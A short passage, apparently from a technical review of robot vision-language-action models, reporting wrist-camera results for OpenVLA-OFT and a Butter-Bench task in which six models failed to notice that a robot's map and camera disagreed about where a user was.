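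The wrist camera also helped when both cameras worked. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% after the outside camera moved, compared with 16.8% for the version without a wrist camera, but it did slightly worse than that version when the arm started in a new position. These simulated results cover only cameras, and the models in Nguyen and colleagues' real-robot tests used camera images and joint positions, so neither set of results shows how much depth or touch would add.

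In one Butter-Bench task, a real robot's map and camera disagreed. The map marked where a user was supposed to be, but the user had moved and the camera showed nobody there. The robot had to notice this and ask where the user had gone. All six models failed on all five attempts, while all three people succeeded. Labeling the map with the time of its last update might help, since the small models that Carletti and colleagues tested usually preferred the newer source when both had time stamps.
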